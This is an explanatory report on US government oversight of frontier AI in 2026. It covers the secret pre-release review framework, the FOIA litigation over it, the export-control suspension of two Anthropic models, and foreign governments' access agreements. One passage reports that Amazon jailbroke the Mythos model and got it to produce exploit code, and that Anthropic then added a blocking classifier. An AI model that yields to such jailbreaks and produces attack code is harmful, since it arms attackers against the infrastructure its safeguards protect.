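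The test results may also have become harder to see. Sen. Budd's office (2026) published a letter in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the order. His office later handled the government's response to the lawsuit over the review framework.

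### What Executive Order 14409 called for

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Among other things, it gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

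The other was to design a voluntary framework through which an AI developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30-day review period back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before the model's release. The order sets no length for the stage when only those partners have the model, so other customers could wait much longer than 30 days. This would matter to a foreign government with a contract for a company's "latest" model, because the contract might not specify whether a model counts as available once the first partners have it.

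The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves these data terms to the framework. It contains no price and no procedure for a developer to withdraw.

The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence. The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued, and its *Complaint* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group has a point about the pressure on companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the suspension of two Anthropic models, and a developer might well think it risky to decline a voluntary review after that. Whether any developer has declined is not public.

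A separate part of the order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and the AI industry that would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy, the press release did not identify the participating companies, the terms on which they take part or the legal authority for the programme. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed a 2015 law that protects companies when they share cybersecurity information. The government later cited the same law as a reason to withhold records.

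### What officials said in August

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report quoted by Protect Democracy.

Administration officials briefed the industry the next day. Executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that several of the leading companies had not seen the details before that meeting (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Semafor also pointed out that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join a framework they hadn't read.

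Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, although Mitchell reports that officials were considering adding them. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

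Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American company could sign an access agreement with a foreign ministry and then be unable to deliver new models on time.

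It is also unclear whether the companies saw a finished version. The White House official called the framework complete on August 3, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the companies reviewed "the current draft" on August 4. She may have used "draft" loosely, or officials may have been willing to revise a finished text after hearing from the companies.

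The table grades the four terms for both arrangements.

| Term | CAISI testing agreements | Review framework |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Not public | Not public |
| Data handling | Official summary, with no rules on retention | Press report only: secure storage, restricted staff access and access logs |
| Exclusivity | Official summary: agreements with five companies; any promise to test first is not public | Official summary: up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners |
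| Termination | Not public | Not public, though participation is voluntary |

Senators and outside organizations objected to the secrecy. In an August letter from Sen. Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right called for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

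### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, which describes its mission as preventing the United States from becoming more authoritarian, filed information requests on August 7 with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, and the names of participating and invited companies. It also asked for the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the companies involved and the legal authority for it.

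It also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. An agency has 10 days to decide whether to grant this. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement by a lawyer for the group, describes how the agencies responded. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP wrote that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. The other two agencies had not acknowledged the requests by the end of the month.

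ONCD's excuse was at least partly true. The *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests, which is large for a small office that received only 13 new requests that quarter.

Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. It asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30, along with a Vaughn index of anything withheld. It argued that the records would quickly lose their value because companies release new models every few weeks or months and the government makes new access decisions each time.

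Protect Democracy expected the government to invoke classification. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order required only the process for benchmarking models to be classified, and that nothing in the order provides for a classified framework. The order's text supports this reading, because the word "classified" appears in the paragraph on benchmarks but not in the one on the framework. An agency could still classify a document later if its contents meet the legal test.

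By September 15, OSTP had released the first 132 pages of records, which Protect Democracy shared with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. Almost every page was blank. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) writes that the records revealed almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

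The two sides also reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request from six categories to four: the text of the framework, documents identifying trusted partners, records given to AI companies that disclose GOLD EAGLE's terms, and records on the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for lists of the participating AI companies. Narrowing a request is a common way to get a faster answer, and it gives the agency less reason to object to the burden.

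On October 30, ONCD sent Protect Democracy a letter declining to produce key documents despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the Vaughn index online. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them.

### The Vaughn index

The index covers all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the entries.

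| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government invoked Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is close to the standard for top-secret information, which is "exceptionally grave damage". The government's claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document afterwards. American rules permit the government to classify a record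 after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to be involved in the decision. The date of classification would help show which explanation is right.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The law might cover parts of the correspondence about partners. It applies less naturally to a framework that officials wrote, unless the text includes technical material from the companies.

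Under Exemption 5, the government invokes the privileges for internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The case for withholding the draft order is fairly strong, because it was a draft and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. The case for withholding the framework is more doubtful. Courts generally do not let an agency use the deliberative privilege to hide a policy it has adopted, and officials had gone through the framework with outside companies. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so the result may depend on whether the framework went to the president or his close advisers.

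The government says it applied Exemption 4 to the 28 partner records because it derived the names in them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. The exemption requires that commercial information come "from a person" outside the government. Officials wrote the emails, but the government can argue that the names in them are still the companies' confidential information. Protect Democracy could answer that the government's decision to approve a partner is its own information, even if a company first suggested the name.

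There are reasonable grounds for keeping some of the names secret. A hospital or power company with early access to a model that is very good at hacking would attract thieves. A competitor could also use the lists to approach a company's customers. These arguments are much weaker for the framework's general rules, such as how long the government may keep a model.

The government also says that none of the 60 pages contains non-exempt material it could reasonably separate and release. This is a strong claim about a seven-page framework, given that people briefed on it had already described its main provisions to reporters. Their anonymous accounts make it less plausible that every sentence would cause harm if released, though such accounts do not usually oblige the government to release a document.

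Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November, and there appears to have been no ruling or further release since. If Protect Democracy contests the withholding, the judge can read the records privately before deciding.

### What the withheld records reveal

The index still shows that the framework exists as a written text, with a title and a date one day before the order's deadline, which officials had not volunteered. At seven pages, the framework is unlikely to contain complete rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property. The government may have put the details into separate agreements with each company, which a requester who obtained only the framework would not see.

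The first partner record is dated June 25, so the government was approving early access five weeks before it finished the framework. The next day, CNBC reported in an article that Protect Democracy cites that OpenAI was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request. Some of the records may concern those models. The approvals continued until at least September 17, so by then they were a regular practice, not just an emergency measure in June.

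The government's reason for withholding the names suggests that companies submit lists of customers and officials clear some or all of them. An organization that is not already a customer may therefore have no obvious way to become a trusted partner. If the same method applies to foreign governments, a state would need an American company to propose it and American officials to approve it. The index does not show whether the lists include any foreign governments. It also does not show how many partners there are, since a single email could name one company or many.

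The government identified only the draft order, from nine days before Trump signed the final one, as a record on legal authority. Nobody may have written a separate memo explaining which statute supports the framework. The signed order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". But the search covered four agencies, and a memo could be elsewhere, such as at the Justice Department.

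None of the entries describes terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may take part without written terms, or the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may have the documents. The executive order gave both agencies a role in the clearinghouse, but Protect Democracy did not send requests to either.

It did not send a request to NIST, and it did not ask any agency for CAISI's testing agreements. The government's refusal on October 30 therefore does not settle whether those agreements are exempt. A request for them would be easy to describe because NIST has named the companies and announced the dates. The New York ruling on negotiated contract terms would also help the requester, because CAISI and the companies presumably negotiated the clauses. The government could still claim that parts are classified, particularly any about testing in classified settings.

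## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which already had a testing agreement with the department, switched both models off worldwide that evening. The department had not ended or amended any contract between Anthropic and its customers. The episode shows that an access agreement may give a foreign government little protection once the supplier's home government objects.

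### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable and Mythos, on June 9. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and only trusted members of the Project Glasswing programme could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

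The letter imposed a licence requirement and did not order a shutdown. American customers could legally have kept their access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. In her sworn statement for Protect Democracy, El-Mallawany says the directive led to a worldwide suspension within ninety minutes. The records request attached to her statement suggests that ninety minutes was a deadline set by the directive. Anthropic says the directive took effect immediately.

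On June 26, Lutnick let listed organizations use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

### What became public

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the government does not make these letters public. The government had often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

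Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, four days after Anthropic received it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The Pentagon contracts, by comparison, took more than a year to become public.

Only quotations from the June 26 letter became public. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter allowed more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos. The annex naming them was still not public when El-Mallawany signed her statement in September. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

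| Item | What the public has |
|---|---|
| June 12 directive | The letter, published by Bloomberg |
| Legal basis | Two provisions cited in the letter |
| Reasons | A general risk stated in the letter, plus competing accounts from officials and Anthropic |
| Permitted list of June 26 | The approximate number of organizations, but not the list |
| June 30 withdrawal | Anthropic's announcement and press quotations from the letter |

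Members of Congress also relied on outside accounts. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent by the Office of Rep. Liccardo on June 18, bases its description of the directive on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. It mistakenly cites the regulation under Title 14 of the federal code instead of Title 15.

### The government's security case

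Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

An administration official gave more detail in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems.

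The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's, and calls the facts murky. Amazon's involvement makes the warning somewhat more credible, since Amazon had little obvious reason to damage a company it partly owns.

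Anthropic responded that the jailbreak exposed no unusual capabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown denied foreign intelligence services very little that they could not get elsewhere.

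However, the company's first statement had mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. Anthropic's comparison also covers only the examples in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have got more out of the same technique, although Anthropic says it unlocked only routine defensive work.

Accounts also differ on what the government knew. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before release and approved it, which seems to conflict with the official's claim that the administration had asked for a pause. Different offices may have given different answers. Submitting a model to government testers did not protect Anthropic from an order by the same department three days after launch.

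More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Critics suspected the government of holding a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon was already fighting the company in court and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI also came under pressure and limited its new models to approved partners at the government's request.

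### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country, was unprecedented.

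The harder legal question is whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the reply, never leave the company's servers.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might have been controlling. The weights fit most clearly, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Dangerous outputs might also qualify, because the regulations cover information needed to develop certain controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign use on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those outputs. The third possibility is that any use of the running model is an export, which he thinks is far from clear.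 He finds the legal framework at least "facially plausible", unlike the earlier supply-chain designation.

He was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to its text, points out that the letter targets the models and does not mention individual outputs. That makes it harder to defend the letter with the second theory.

The essay also doubts that access amounts to a "release" of technology. Under the rules, giving something to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if there is a release. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.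 By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use into a release.

Commerce's record also supports the sceptics. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce clearly had that power already.

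Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 to overturn the directive. The company claimed in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop. Even if Legion's legal argument is right, a foreign ministry making the same argument would have had no access to the model while it waited for a court to rule.

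### How an export control overrides a contract

Suppose a foreign ministry has paid for a year's access to an American model, and the company has promised 90 days' notice before any interruption.

1. Commerce sends the company an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, and nobody has to tell the ministry.
2. The company now needs a licence to keep serving the ministry. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The ministry cannot waive the requirement, because the company owes compliance to the US government and not to its customer.
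3. The company can apply for a licence, but Commerce decides whether and when to grant it.
4. Meanwhile, the company suspends the ministry's access. If it can't separate foreign users from American ones, it may have to suspend everyone.
5. The ministry can then look to its contract for money or help, but the contract cannot authorize the company to break American law.

At the fifth step, the ministry is likely to find that a clause in the contract excuses the company. Commercial technology contracts often let a supplier suspend a service that the law forbids it to provide. Many also have a force majeure clause, which excuses failures caused by events outside a party's control, often including government action. Even without either clause, American contract law generally excuses a company when an unexpected government order prevents it from performing, provided the company was not at fault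 and had not accepted that risk.

A customer might have argued that the June order was within Anthropic's control because, according to Sacks, the company brought it on itself by declining to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic would presumably have answered that the order was an overreaction to a minor finding. The wording of the clause could decide such a dispute. Some clauses excuse any failure that results from a government order, while others require the supplier to have taken reasonable steps to avoid it.

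An agreement could still limit the disruption by requiring the company to tell the customer within hours, refund prepaid fees, apply for a licence on the customer's behalf and provide an older model in the meantime. The last requirement would have been useful in June, because Anthropic's older models were unaffected. A supplier's standard terms may include such promises, but a government that has negotiated its own terms may have different ones. Anthropic apologized to customers for the disruption, but neither its June 12 statement nor its June 30 announcement mentions refunds or compensation.

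A ministry might do better by choosing its own country's law and courts for the contract. Those courts could then award damages if the company had accepted the risk of export controls. They could also order the company to restore access, but the company could not obey both that order and the export controls.

### The conditions of the withdrawal

Lutnick's June 30 letter said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A foreign customer's access therefore depends partly on promises to Washington that the customer has no part in and cannot check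 Anthropic is keeping.

The promise to report malicious activity is also relevant to data handling. Anthropic had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable from the start so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A foreign ministry would want to know whether Anthropic could classify cybersecurity work by the ministry's officials as suspicious and pass details to the US government.

When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. A contract that guaranteed access to "Fable 5" by name would not necessarily have protected a customer against this change.

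### Foreign governments' reactions

The European Union is the clearest case of a foreign public body losing access. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is unclear whether they had signed anything by then, or whether any foreign government had written terms on notice, compensation or suspension by the United States.

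Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and it is unclear whether the order interrupted any of the institute's work. The official record for GOV.UK Chat lists an older Claude model, which the order did not cover.

The European Commission said it was assessing the suspension's practical effect on European users and warned against measures that discriminated against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She wanted faster action to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar point in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026): "It is never a good idea to have one option."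 In these remarks, the officials appealed to partnership and sovereignty and did not allege a breach of contract.

A second supplier would have helped with this order, which named only Anthropic's models. OpenAI's restricted release two weeks later suggests that a second supplier would help less if both were American.

At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by the Grenada Chronicle. The scheme Lutnick set up on June 26 started with American institutions. Semafor reported that officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor also reported that foreign governments did not know when they would get access. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the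 US government on extending Mythos to its international partners. In July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would regain access.

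## Agreements between US companies and other national governments

Australia, Malta and Estonia have signed agreements with American AI companies, and none has a frontier developer at home. A treaty guarantee would have to protect states in roughly this position. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government could threaten to compel the company to keep supplying Claude, but Malta has no comparable power over OpenAI.

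Australia has released by far the most documents. Malta's government has refused to publish its agreement, and the best evidence on Estonia's terms comes from a journalist.

| Agreement | Form and users | Price | Data handling | Exclusivity | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Australian Treasury, June 2025 | Contract; number of users not public | Official summary: A$50,000 in total | Not public | Not public | Official summary: 12-month term; early exit not public |
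| Anthropic and Australia, April 2026 | Non-binding memorandum; no user numbers | Full text published: silent | Full text published: silent | Full text published: not exclusive | Full text published: silent |
| OpenAI and Malta, May 2026 | Signed agreement, legal force unclear; about 32,000 people have finished the required course | Not public | Not public | Official summary: Microsoft also takes part | Not public |
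| OpenAI and Estonia, February 2025 | Partnership, run through a foundation; 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers planned | Not public | Press report only: no training on student data, storage in agreed data centres | Official summary: open to other suppliers | Not public |

### Australia's first ChatGPT contract

The Australian Treasury bought a year of OpenAI's software in June 2025 for A$50,000. It was OpenAI's first contract with the federal government, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). The Commonwealth Grants Commission, which advises on sharing tax revenue among the states, followed with a 12-month contract for A$25,000. Both contracts were below A$80,000, so neither agency had to hold an open tender, and each invited only OpenAI to bid.

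Contract totals are easy to find in Australia. According to a form that the Australian Treasury sent OpenAI, a new supplier's address appears on AusTender, the government's public tender website, once a contract reaches A$10,000. The A$50,000 figure for the OpenAI deal presumably came from AusTender, so it counts as an official summary and not just a press report. Treasury also publishes a list, *Treasury contracts*, with an assurance that none of the contracts on it contains inappropriate confidentiality provisions. The list starts at A$100,000, so neither it nor the assurance covers the OpenAI deal.

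Nobody can work out a price per user from the total without knowing how many people got access. The Department of Finance has released receipts for individual parliamentarians' ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, which show a price of US$20 a month plus 10% tax, or about A$33 in October 2024. At that rate, A$50,000 would cover roughly 125 people for a year. However, ChatGPT Plus is a consumer product whose price OpenAI already advertises, and Treasury probably bought a business version at a different price.

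### What Treasury released

Under Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982, an agency must show that disclosure would be against the public interest to withhold internal deliberations (section 47C) or certain business information (section 47G). It does not have to show this for information given to the government in confidence (section 45) or for trade secrets and commercially valuable information (section 47). In Britain, by contrast, the public interest can override a company's commercial interests. An AI company that wants to keep its contract terms secret is therefore somewhat better protected in Australia, at least if the information fits section 45 or 47.

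The Australian Treasury's most useful release is a set of emails it exchanged with OpenAI in June 2025, in the last days before the signing. It published them that December (Australian Treasury, 2025). Treasury asked OpenAI to change the contract, saying it understood that the company "may be reluctant to amend" it but that Treasury was obliged to ask. It also asked whether the 12-month term began when it paid the invoice. On June 18 an official confirmed that OpenAI had the full list of Treasury's feedback. By June 23 both sides had signed the order form, and Treasury had chosen June 24 as its start date.

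The readable text does not include the changes Treasury wanted or OpenAI's response to them. Treasury redacted parts of these emails under section 47, the exemption for commercially valuable information. The signed contract may therefore be OpenAI's standard one, or it may have extra clauses on subjects such as privacy or payment.

Still, the emails show that a national economics ministry started from OpenAI's contract and had to ask for changes, expecting resistance. A contract alone would not reveal this about the ministry's bargaining power. The ministry was spending only A$50,000, so OpenAI had little financial reason to negotiate. A government buying for all its ministries would presumably get better terms, though one that had given up its own frontier AI would have fewer alternatives it could threaten to use instead.

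OpenAI was about to launch an "economic blueprint" for Australia and asked whether it could mention at the event or in press interviews that Treasury was a customer. An official replied, "the answer is no." The blueprint takes up much of the release and appears in the same email thread as the sale. It recommends policies that would benefit OpenAI, including approving AI suppliers in advance so that agencies can buy from them faster, and changing copyright law to help AI developers.

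Treasury also removed every page it considered fully exempt or irrelevant. Blacking out those pages would have shown that they existed and often how long the missing passages were. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order form was among the removed pages or fell outside the request. Order forms for software usually state the number of licences and the price of each.

A second release from the Australian Treasury (2025) is a brief for the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, who was due to meet OpenAI on September 18, 2025. It covers skills, productivity, and data centres, including their energy and water use. Treasury redacted names and some business information. The brief suggests that Chalmers ask about OpenAI's partnerships with the public sector, but its readable text does not mention that his own department was an OpenAI customer. Neither the emails nor the brief gives a price, a data rule, an exclusivity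 clause or a way to end the contract early.

A third release from the Australian Treasury contains papers about OpenAI that staff prepared for the Treasury Secretary, the department's top official, or that the Secretary received. Treasury's description of the release does not mention a contract. Its log of releases, *Department policy documents*, lists the emails under the title "Open AI". Anyone looking for contract terms would have to open each file.

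### The memorandum with Anthropic

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on April 1, 2026, while Dario Amodei was visiting Canberra. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) is public in full and, like Britain's memoranda, has no legal force. It does not give Anthropic preferential treatment in procurement or stop the government from making similar arrangements with other companies. The minister who signed it also signed the department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) three weeks later.

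Two clauses in the Anthropic memorandum concern access. In one, Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards benefiting local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. In the other, the two sides will explore how the public service could use Anthropic's models. Neither clause specifies the amount of use or its price. The only sum of money appears in Anthropic's own announcement, which describes A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions that will use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The memorandum does not mention this money, so the public cannot tell from it how long the support will last or what happens afterwards.

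In response to one of the information requests about the memorandum, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released a 43-page file in September. It includes a draft of the memorandum that is almost identical to the text the department had put online five months earlier. The department withheld one three-page document entirely as commercially valuable and another as confidential. Neither has a readable title, so they could be company proposals, investment plans or something closer to contract terms.

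The most informative document in the file is a brief for the ministers who were to meet Amodei. According to the brief, the memorandum will work like a "head agreement", under which individual departments might negotiate more detailed deals with Anthropic on AI safety or the public service's use of AI. Someone who asks the industry department for "the Anthropic agreement" could therefore receive the full memorandum but not see any price or exit clause in those later deals.

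The brief also lists Australia's aims for the meeting, which were to mark the signing, to stress that the country had to manage AI's effects on its economy and society, and to have Anthropic invest and operate in Australia in line with the national interest. The list does not include guaranteed access to Claude. Another released briefing, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), adds that officials wanted Anthropic to commit to working with Australia on frontier AI safety and wanted to understand the company's objections to Australian copyright law. Perhaps officials took access for granted because anyone could buy Claude commercially, an assumption that looked less safe after the June export controls than it had in April.

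Anthropic was interested in Australia's renewable energy for data centres, according to the April brief. The department blacked out one of the two points under "What they want". Many states that might join a treaty would not have the land and power that Australia could offer.

Other releases mostly show how the text was drafted. On the evening of February 3, 2026, an industry department official emailed the final drafts of "MOUs with leading AI companies" to colleagues across the government and asked for any objections within two days. In the email, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released with heavy redactions, the official wrote that only minor changes had been made since the previous version. The short deadline would be worrying for a binding contract, but it is easy to understand here because the MOUs commit nobody to anything.

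In March an official suggested also discussing "model training" at a meeting about the memorandum, according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The phrase could refer to copyright, training models in Australian data centres, or using government data, none of which the signed text covers. Emails with the company about OpenAI's December 2025 Australian announcement deal with a press release, a blog post and an event schedule (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

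### Australia's shared gateway to AI models

Australia has also built a service that reduces its dependence on any one supplier. The Department of Finance's *Estimates Brief* (2026), prepared for a parliamentary budget hearing in May, describes a "model brokerage" service then being trialled. An agency's software connects to a single government-run gateway, which passes its requests to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Agencies do not have to negotiate a separate contract with each company. If one company raised its prices, the government could send requests to another company's model without every agency having to rebuild its connection, though software tuned to one model may work less well with another.

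The department also began a trial of GovAI Chat, an assistant for public servants, on April 28, 2026. The eight-week trial could take up to 5,000 people, and the department planned to expand it to as many as 20,000. Staff could enter only public information and material at the lowest official classification.

The data terms are clearer here than in the Treasury contract or the memorandum. According to the brief, the data is processed in Australia and controlled by the public service, and the system keeps logs for auditors. The suppliers' written promises could be narrower than this, as with Britain's GOV.UK Chat. Hosting a model in Australia does not free an American supplier from US export law.

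The government has set aside A$166.4 million over three years to expand the platform and build and pilot the assistant. The brief does not separate payments to AI model companies from the cost of staff, security and hosting. It notes that the government published a template contract for AI purchases on October 25, 2025, four months after Treasury signed with OpenAI. As with GSA's standard clause, individual agencies may agree to different terms.

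### Malta's free subscriptions

On May 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership "to bring ChatGPT Plus to all citizens" of Malta, and called it a world first. According to the Government of Malta (2026), however, people first had to complete a course of about two hours to get a free year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot.

The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 people had registered for and started the programme, whose name means "AI for all", within seven weeks. By early November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished the course. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* estimates that roughly 574,000 people were eligible, so under 6% of them had finished. The number with ChatGPT Plus is probably lower, since some people will have chosen Copilot and others may never have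 activated a subscription.

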